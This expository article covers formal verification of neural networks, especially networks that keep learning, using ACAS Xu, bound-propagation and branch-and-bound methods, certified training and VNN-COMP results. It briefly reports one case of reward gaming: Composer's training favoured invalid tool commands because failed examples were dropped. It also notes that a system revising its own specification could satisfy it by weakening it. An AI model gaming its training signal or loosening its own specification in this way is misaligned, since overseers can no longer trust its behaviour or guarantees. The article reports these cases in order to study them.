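# Formal verification of neural networks that keep learning: what can be proved and what cannot

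## What does it mean to verify a network that keeps learning?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated constraint for every input in a stated set. Flinkow notes in *Formal Verification of Continuous-Learning Cyber-Physical Systems* that most verification approaches assume the model stops learning once it is in service. Many real systems don't meet that assumption. Developers retrain them, sometimes several times a day, and some systems keep adjusting while they run. A proof about last week's network is still correct for that version, but it doesn't cover the network as it has changed since.

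### A network, a training rule and a specification

A neural network is a function f_θ(x), where x is the input, such as a list of measurements or pixel values, and θ (theta) is the network's many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The network computes in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights and constants together make up θ.

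Training is a rule that changes θ. Given data D, the rule produces an update u, and the new parameters are θ′ = θ + u. Usually u nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error on D. The rule only improves the fit to D, unless it is designed to do more.

A *specification* is the constraint to prove, written as a formula. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form as "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P selects the relevant inputs and Q is the condition the output must meet.

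The standard example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles, two speeds) and gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that these networks ought to have. The third concerns an intruder dead ahead and closing. Its P is a box in the five-dimensional input space:

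- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from one's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is very nearly the opposite direction;
- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

Q is the property that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. Q does not apply to three of the 45 networks, which cover cases where the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are still 60 seconds or more from losing their vertical separation. Katz and colleagues proved Q for the other 42 in just under eight hours of total computing time.

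### Testing and proving

Engineers had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues call this insufficient for showing that faulty behaviour does not exist. The inputs vary continuously, so any finite number of tests leaves gaps, and neural networks are known to react badly to tiny input changes. A proof covers every point in a box of inputs, including those nobody would think to test.

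Better sampling narrows the gaps between tested inputs but doesn't close them. SobolBox, a tool entered in the field's annual competition, spreads its samples evenly over the input set and then searches around the most extreme outputs. When it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, but its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound" in the competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

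A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a plain search for bad inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete under their definition, because every true property gets a "true", although some false ones do too. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. They compute with deliberately loose bounds on the output, and where the bounds are too loose the result is what *FAME* (2026) describes as a "don't know" state. Even a complete verifier may not finish in the time available. Katz and colleagues prove their method complete, yet it ran out of time on their seventh property,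 which involved a single network and a very large input box.

If a verifier finds a violating input, anyone can confirm the result by running that input through the network. If it reports that none exists, an outsider needs a *certificate*, a record of the argument that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes one form, a tree that splits the problem into cases, with a small piece of algebra at each leaf that rules out that case. According to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) in *PICID*, only a handful of verifiers produce such proofs.

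In the ACAS Xu study, the eighth property failed. Katz and colleagues found an input on which one network's output differed from the lookup table's, and wrote that retraining would deal with it. They had just proved the third property for 42 networks, including that one. Retraining changes θ, so the existing proof of the third property would cover only the old network, not the retrained one that replaces it.

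### The same question for a learner

For a fixed network the statement to prove is

> for all x in X: f_θ(x) meets φ

where X is the stated set of inputs and φ (phi) the specification. Competition practice has this form built in: Ladner and colleagues define a problem instance as a property, a network and a time limit. For a network that keeps learning, the statement becomes

> for all times t and all x in X: f_θ(t)(x) meets φ, where θ(t+1) = θ(t) + M(θ(t), D(t))

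Here M is the training rule and D(t) is the data that arrives at step t. This adds only one more "for all" in front, but it is difficult to prove because nobody has D(t) at the time of the proof.

Training can break a proved property even in a network with a single parameter. Let the network be f_θ(x) = max(0, θx), with inputs from 0 to 1, and let φ require an output of at most 1. With θ = 0.9, φ provably holds because the largest possible output is 0.9. Suppose we then train the network by gradient descent on the squared error, with step size 0.1, repeatedly using one example with input 0.5 and target 1. The target itself satisfies φ. The first step moves θ to 0.955 and the second to about 1.007, so the network now violates φ at x = 1, an input that never occurred in the training data. Had the example been input 1 with target 0.5, θ would have decreased towards 0.5 and φ would have held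 throughout. Whether φ still holds after training therefore depends on the data, and checking that each example satisfies φ would not have prevented the violation.

One way to cope with unknown data is to demand a guarantee in advance that covers all of it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) defines a safe training rule as one that keeps a chosen measure of bad behaviour below a threshold δ after training on *any* dataset. This definition bounds an average over the old task's inputs (the error rate, in the paper's experiments), which is weaker than a requirement on every x in X. A rule that never changes the network also satisfies it, provided the starting network was acceptable, so safety alone is easy to achieve. The hard part is leaving the network room to learn. The paper's method is to certify a whole region of parameter values and keep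 every update inside it.

The other way is to verify the network at each step while it is in use. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) let the network, the input set and the permitted outputs all vary with time, and verify only the current combination before anything uses the network's output. They argue that a proof in advance would have to cover every input set that might occur and satisfy all the output constraints at once, which is often intractable. Verifying at each step avoids that, but the verifier has to meet a deadline every time, and the system has to stop for repairs if a check fails. It also proves much less, because successful checks up to today don't show that the network will meet its constraints for all t.

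The problem is harder in a *closed loop*, where the network's outputs change its surroundings and therefore its next inputs. For example, the traffic an aircraft meets depends on whether it turned left or right. If the network also learns from these inputs, D(t) depends partly on the network's earlier outputs.

This already happens in commercial software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on its own users' reactions. Cursor serves a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and can ship the result as often as every five hours. At first the developers discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool such as a file reader. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks the model was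 likely to fail, because those failures were dropped from the data before they could be penalised. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. A guarantee that holds for every D would cover this case automatically, but one that restricts D to "realistic" data must account for the network's influence on that data.

### Four kinds of change

A network can keep learning in several ways, and they differ in what a proof has to track. The *learned state* is everything that learning changes and that affects behaviour.

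**Retraining between releases** is the mildest case. The developer trains the network, freezes θ and ships it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on all the data at intervals, despite the cost. The shipped product's learned state is just θ, since the training data and training machinery stay with the developer. Each release is therefore a new fixed-network problem, and the developer can spend as long on it as the schedule allows. But a network retrained from scratch may differ greatly from its predecessor, so little of the old proof may be reusable.

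**Continual learning in use** means that θ changes while the system is working. Van de Ven and colleagues define continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose distribution changes. The learned state now includes more than θ. Many optimisers (the programs that compute u) keep running averages of past updates, so two systems with identical parameters and identical new data can take different next steps. Many learners also store old examples and rehearse them. A proof about the next step has to include these averages and stored examples, or hold for any value of them. Composer falls between this kind and the last because its weights stay fixed for some hours and each new version has to pass a set of evaluations before release, which is testing in the sense above. Cursor has described a similar cycle for its code-completion model, Tab, in which rolling out a version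 and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

**Updating a model of the environment** can leave the network parameters θ unchanged. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want vehicles and robots to keep an explicit description of their surroundings, such as a map or a graph of objects and their relations, and to refine it as observations come in. A planner that uses the description will act differently when it changes, so the description is part of the learned state. A proof about the network alone still holds after such an update, but a proof about the vehicle may not if it assumed the old map.

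**A system that rewrites its own program or training method** can change the most. M, which was fixed in the formula above, can now change, along with the layout of the network and the code around it, and the learned state is the whole program. The question of verification then touches on general limits to what any procedure can decide about arbitrary programs. The specification might also be open to revision. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) studies AI-proposed revisions to a specification and requires, among other things, that they preserve a core fixed by the designer. Some such requirement is needed because a system could most easily meet its specification by weakening it.

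### Catastrophic forgetting and distribution shift

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the tendency of neural networks to lose old behaviour, fast and drastically, when they train on something new. It happens because old and new tasks share the same parameters, so an update that suits the new task moves them away from values that suited the old one. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found the damage to be worse than Hinton and co-workers had guessed in 1986. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton's group thought that many small changes might mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if the training interleaves them, so the cause is not a lack of room in the network. The problem persists in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 new facts and then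 tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all parameters, by 71% with a popular method that trains a small add-on, and by 11% with their own method, which changes only the few memory slots most specific to the new material. The loss was less extreme in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), where training on medical questions cut one model's result on school mathematics by 32.5%, or by 2.5% when the training examples were selected more carefully. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) surveys earlier studies, including one in which some models degrade sharply and others barely change.

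The encouraging numbers are less useful for verification than they look, because they are all averages over a test set, while φ must hold for every input in X. A network could keep its average score through an update and still violate φ at a single point, as the toy network did at x = 1. Methods that reduce forgetting make the old behaviour more likely to survive, which is valuable, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues rightly point out that this is not certification.

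*Distribution shift* is a change in the inputs a system receives, compared with those its developers trained or tested it on. A measured error rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so it can become inaccurate when the mix changes. The ACAS Xu proof avoids this problem because it holds for every point in its box, whether such encounters are common or rare. However, it does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet, because the box ends at 1,800. The boundary is much harder to draw for images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will really encounter mostly have no precise definition, so people approximate them by small regions around each training example. A camera on a moving car will soon capture an image outside all of these regions. In another kind of shift, often called concept drift, the process behind the data changes, so the same input may require a different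 output. A network can then still satisfy φ after φ has stopped being the right requirement. In a system that learns in use, the unfamiliar inputs also become training data, so the shift changes θ as well as x.

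## How is a fixed network verified?

A ReLU network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs. Computers can analyze weighted sums exactly and quickly, but the ReLU's bend at zero makes verification difficult. A neuron is *stable* if its weighted sum is positive for every input in the set X, or negative for every one, and the verifier can then replace its ReLU with a straight line. A neuron is *unstable* if its sum is positive for some inputs in X and negative for others. Verification methods differ mostly in how they treat unstable neurons.

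A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods:

> h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h1 − 2·h2, for x from −1 to 1

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6, which is easy to check by hand. When x is below 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. When x is between 0 and 0.5, only h1 is active, so y = x. When x is above 0.5, both are active, so y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The maximum of y is therefore 0.5, at x = 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.6. A network of realistic size can have far too many of these linear pieces to list.

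### Exact encodings

A constraint solver can look for a counterexample directly. The user writes the network as a set of equations, adds the condition y > 0.6, and asks the solver for values that satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the property holds.

Without the ReLUs this would be a linear program, meaning a list of linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method has solved those efficiently since the 1940s. Each unstable ReLU adds a choice between two cases. The example has four combinations, and each leads to a contradiction:

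- both neurons active: x ≥ 0.5, but 1 − x > 0.6 needs x < 0.4;
- only h1 active: x ≤ 0.5, but also x > 0.6;
- neither active: 0 > 0.6;
- only h2 active: x ≤ 0, but also x ≥ 0.5.

With n unstable neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network that would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The 2017 Reluplex paper showed that a solver can often skip nearly all of them. Reluplex extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs. It starts from values that may violate some constraints, including the link between a neuron's sum and its output, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs to that neuron. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons tightened the limits on the others enough that none remained unstable. Proving the third ACAS Xu property for all 42 networks took 52,080 splits in total. Reluplex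 also answered eight simple queries about these networks, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Among general-purpose solvers, given four hours per query, Z3 and CVC4 answered none of the eight and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, is still in use and under development.

Mixed-integer programming reaches the same goal with a different encoding. It gives each unstable neuron a switch d that must be 0 or 1. If z is the neuron's incoming sum, h its output, and l and u are known limits on z, the constraints are

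> h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0, so the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. An optimiser such as Gurobi can then search over the values of the switches. Reluplex and the mixed-integer encoding are both complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Both are slow on large networks, and *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a recent shift from mixed-integer encodings towards bound propagation.

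### Intervals and linear bounds

*Bound propagation* trades exactness for speed. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1]. The sum x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so h2 lies in [0, 0.5]. The upper bound on y combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, which gives 1 − 2·0 = 1.

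This bound is sound, since y never exceeds 1, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 0.6. The bound is loose because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, when h1 reaches 1 only at x = 1, where h2 is 0.5, not 0. This looseness builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, but the whole calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x. Instead of two numbers, each neuron gets two straight lines, one below its output and one above. For an unstable neuron whose sum z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the lines are

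> α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line goes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because every such line stays on or below the ReLU. Letting the switch d in the mixed-integer encoding take fractional values also gives the upper line, so linear bounds relax the exact problem by dropping the either-or choice.

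In the example, h1 has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. An upper bound on y needs this upper line for h1, which counts positively, and the lower line α(x − 0.5) for h2, which counts negatively:

> y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

The bound depends heavily on α. With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it can reach 3. With α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x. This is the best slope, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 0.6. At x = 0.5 the upper line for h1 is at 0.75 although h1 is only 0.5, and no slope for h2 can compensate, because h2 is 0 there and its lower line can't be above 0.

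CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this to deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines until only the input x remains. The maximum of the resulting linear expression over a box is easy to compute. The limits l and u for each hidden neuron come from the same kind of calculation on the layers before it. Plain CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule, while its extension α-CROWN tunes them by gradient steps, as in training. Every permitted slope gives a true bound, so the verifier can stop tuning at any time and use the current bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN as sound but incomplete.

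### Zonotopes and star sets

A third family of methods follows the whole set of possible values through the network. A *zonotope* is a set described by a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. In the example, let x = e1. A standard rule encloses each unstable ReLU in a sloping strip and adds a new symbol for the strip's width:

> h1 = 0.25 + 0.5·e1 + 0.25·e2
>
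> h2 = 0.0625 + 0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e3

In y = h1 − 2·h2 the symbol e1 cancels, leaving 0.125 + 0.25·e2 − 0.375·e3, which lies between −0.5 and 0.75. The upper end matches the best linear bound. This cancellation would not happen with intervals, because they don't include the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

*Star sets* add linear constraints on the symbols, so the verifier can cut a set exactly where a neuron switches on. The example then splits into the same three pieces as in the calculation by hand, with no slack. Exact star sets are complete for ReLU networks, but the number of pieces can double with each unstable neuron. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, therefore starts with approximate sets and uses exact ones only when it has to. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that if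 a property fails, NNV's exact analysis can return every violating input rather than a single one. This could help a developer who wants to know how much of the input space is affected.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* combines the fast, incomplete methods with the slow, exact ones. It computes a bound and, if the bound is too loose, splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately.

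In the example, split at x = 0. For x from −1 to 0 both neurons are inactive, so y = 0. For x from 0 to 1, h1 is simply x, and with slope α = 0.5 for h2 the bound becomes

> y ≤ x − 2·0.5·(x − 0.5) = 0.5

Both parts are below 0.6, so a single split proves the property. The better slope also changed from 0.25 to 0.5, which is why verifiers tune the slopes again in each part.

Splitting works with intervals too, but less well. If the verifier keeps halving every part it can't settle, intervals need six parts to prove y ≤ 0.6. This method can never prove y ≤ 0.5, although it is true, because the interval bound on any part from 0.5 to a larger number b is b. A bound that is quick to compute may therefore require more computation overall than a slower one.

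The split at x = 0 divides the input range and also separates the active and inactive cases of h1. In larger networks, splitting inputs and splitting neurons are different strategies. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes dividing an input box into tens of thousands of pieces on a graphics processor (GPU). An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split neurons instead. Neuron splitting also gives completeness for ReLU networks, because only linear functions remain once every unstable neuron is fixed as active or inactive. This argument fails for smoothly curved functions such as tanh, because no finite number of splits makes a curve straight.

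But the argument assumes that the bounding method uses the splits. Suppose the verifier had split on h2 first. Neither half would have an upper bound below 0.75, so it would have to split on h1 as well. When both neurons are active, y = 1 − x. Plain bound propagation maximises this over the original box and gets 2, at x = −1, even though this case requires x ≥ 0.5. The bound is too loose to be useful, and the verifier can't tighten it because no unstable neurons remain to split.

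β-CROWN, published by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for building a constraint into an optimisation. Because x − 0.5 is never negative in this case, adding β(x − 0.5) with β ≥ 0 can only raise the right-hand side:

> y ≤ 1 − x + β(x − 0.5)

With β = 1 this is 0.5 for every x in the box. As with the slopes, any permitted β gives a true bound, so the verifier can tune α and β together by gradient steps. Earlier branch-and-bound tools called a linear-programming solver for every part, and GPUs do not speed up such solvers well. β-CROWN needs mainly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound thousands of parts at once. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousandfold over the older approach.

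The order of splits also affects how many cases the verifier must check. Splitting on h1 first settles the example in two cases, while splitting on h2 first takes four. In a large network, a poor order can cause a timeout on a problem that a better order would settle in seconds, so verifiers estimate how much each candidate split would improve the bound. Some test the most promising candidates with a quick round of bound propagation before choosing.

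Most verifiers compute the limits l and u on hidden neurons only once, at the start, because recomputing them for every part takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses bounds the verifier already has to cut away inputs that can't violate the property, which reduces the need to split. In the example, slope 0 gave y ≤ (x + 1)/2. A violation needs y > 0.6, so it could only occur where x > 0.2, and the verifier can shrink the box from [−1, 1] to [0.2, 1]. On this smaller box, h1 is stable and slope 0.5 for h2 gives y ≤ 0.5, which completes the proof without a split. The flat bound of 0.75 was the tightest single bound on the original box, but it would have cut nothing away. For one network with three hidden layers, updating the hidden limits this way took 0.3 seconds per part instead of 10. On some benchmarks, the number of parts fell by as much as 96%.

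NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When the verifier finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the combination and never explores it again. The example has one such combination, h1 inactive with h2 active. In a network of hundreds of neurons, one recorded conflict can rule out a large part of the search.

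*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) added a similar store of conflicts to Marabou and reused it in later queries, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Reusing a conflict is sound only if the new query concerns the same network and is at least as narrow as the old one. A recorded conflict can become false when the parameters change. If training turned the −0.5 inside h2 into +0.5, every x between −0.5 and 0 would produce the combination recorded as impossible.

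According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition again combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The table shows how six entrants worked, based on their developers' descriptions.

| Tool | How it computes bounds | What it does when they are too loose |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with tuned slopes; extra constraints that link several neurons | splits inputs or neurons; uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks |
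| Vibecheck | linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets | splits on a GPU; also uses mixed-integer programming |
| PyRAT | several types of zonotope | splits inputs on small networks, neurons on large ones |
| NeuralSAT | approximate bounds, linear programming | splits neurons and learns from conflicts |
| NNV | approximate star sets | switches to exact star sets where possible |
| CORA | zonotopes | splits inputs and neurons together and narrows down the unsafe inputs |

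α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. A deliberately plain entrant called SuperSimple gives some idea of what splitting contributes. It tunes slopes but never splits, and it proved 544 properties against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, although it also ran without a GPU.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Here, checking a violation only requires running the input through the network.

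For the hard half, they turned a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Take the clause "a or b or not c", and write true as 1 and false as 0. One ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

> 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

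The result is 0 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only choice that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven. If the network computes one such value per clause and adds them up, the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied.

A network's inputs are continuous, though, so a could be 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To exclude such values, the specification can require ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) to be zero, which for a between 0 and 1 happens only when a is exactly 0 or 1. (The condition printed in the original proof doesn't work, since every value between 0 and 1 satisfies it, but this one repairs the proof and the theorem stands.) The network then has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly. Most computer scientists believe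 that no such algorithm exists.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, so a given network may still be easy to verify. Even in the worst case, verification is possible, because a complete method always finishes eventually. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the formulas were small by the standards of logic solvers, but it shows that a problem in a hard class can still be manageable at a useful size.

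In practice, difficulty depends less on the number of neurons than on how many are unstable and how loose the bounds are. If X is small enough, most neurons are stable and the problem is nearly linear. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Difficulty therefore depends on the parameters that training produces as well as on the function they represent.

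### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can use this by training the network in a way that makes the later proof easier. Most of this work concerns *local robustness*, which means that the network must give a particular image the same label when each colour value changes by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each value can change by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

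Interval-based training works as follows:

1. Take a training image and the box of all images within ε of it.
2. Propagate the box through the network with interval bounds.
3. Compute the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, for the worst outputs that the bounds allow.
4. Update the parameters to reduce that loss.

Training with interval bounds teaches the network to classify correctly even under the pessimistic intervals, so the slack in the intervals shrinks during training. Set-based training does the same with zonotopes, and also penalises large output sets so that small changes to the input have less effect on the output. Training has to compute these bounds repeatedly for every example, so speed matters more than tightness. As is typical, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* uses plain CROWN bounds during training, without tuning the slopes, and applies branch and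 bound only to the finished network.

These methods reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained with a recent method that combines an interval loss with an ordinary attack-based loss. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label can't change within ε.

| Data set and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
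|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reaches well above 90% accuracy on it, so certified training at ε = 2/255 lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. Raising ε to 8/255 lowers it by a further 26 points, and the network then mislabels more than two photographs in five, which would be unacceptable in most products. The tradeoff between accuracy and certified robustness may be much better for a controller with a handful of inputs, but these image results are weak evidence about that case.

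Of the two networks at 2/255, the wider one is more accurate but has lower certified accuracy, apparently because the verifier hit its 1,000-second limit twice as often. If the property held in every case that timed out, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the other's 72.6%. So the wider network may well be more robust, even though the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. A developer who picks the network with the higher certified accuracy is partly selecting for ease of proof, which may be sensible for a system that needs a new proof after every update.

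### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from the network f without analysing f's interior. To label an image x, g adds Gaussian (normally distributed) noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

The guarantee rests on a fact about Gaussian noise. If x moves a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies around it overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so the share of copies with a given label can't change much. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g gives the same label to every image within distance

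> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean kind, the square root of the summed squared changes. Nothing in the argument depends on what f looks like inside, so it works for networks far too large for the methods above, and for any type of layer.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If f gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, R rises to 3.81σ, so using 100 times as many copies increases the radius by about half. With σ = 0.25 and colour values from 0 to 1, the radius from 1,000 copies is about 0.62. That covers a change of up to 2.8/255 in each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, which is comparable to the certified training results above.

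The guarantee is weaker than a proof because there is a small chance, 0.1% in this example, that a misleading sample produced a wrong certificate, and because it applies to g rather than f. The deployed system therefore has to run the network many times for every input. Developers also have to train f on noisy images. The noise blurs fine detail, which again reduces accuracy, and a larger σ reduces it more.

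Smoothing is also narrower in scope, because each certificate covers only a ball around a single input. That suits the claim that small changes won't alter a photograph's label, but the ACAS Xu property covers a large box of encounters and would need certificates for enough overlapping balls to fill it. NNV offers a different sampling method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses errors on sample data to set a margin around new predictions. This method bounds the outputs for a whole input set and handles large networks and inputs better, but Kaulen and colleagues note that its guarantees are also only probabilistic.

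## How large a network can be verified, and can the verdict be trusted?

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that supplied many of the examples above, has compared verifiers since 2020 and is the best public measure of what they can prove. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of networks with properties to prove and time limits. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The time limits for one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so most problems get a few minutes or less.

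A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a violation. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and scores nothing for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. Ladner and colleagues describe the July 2026 competition, which had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Each regular benchmark was worth up to 100 points, so the highest possible score in the regular track was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

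| Tool | Score 2025 | Problems settled 2025 (of 2,699) | Score 2026 | Problems settled 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
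| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

Five more tools were new in 2026 and scored between 0 and 1,000.5.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the regular track, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 violations. This is not a success rate for neural networks in general, because people tend to propose problems that today's tools have some chance of solving. Also, 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. Without safeNLP, the figure is 92%.

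Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second, within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while α,β-CROWN builds on research dating back to 2018. If verifiers become this quick to write, there will be many more of them, and users will need a way to judge their answers other than by the developers' reputations.

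### Parameter count is a poor guide

The table lists seven benchmarks from 2026 in rough order of network size, with the number of problems that α,β-CROWN settled.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |
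| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

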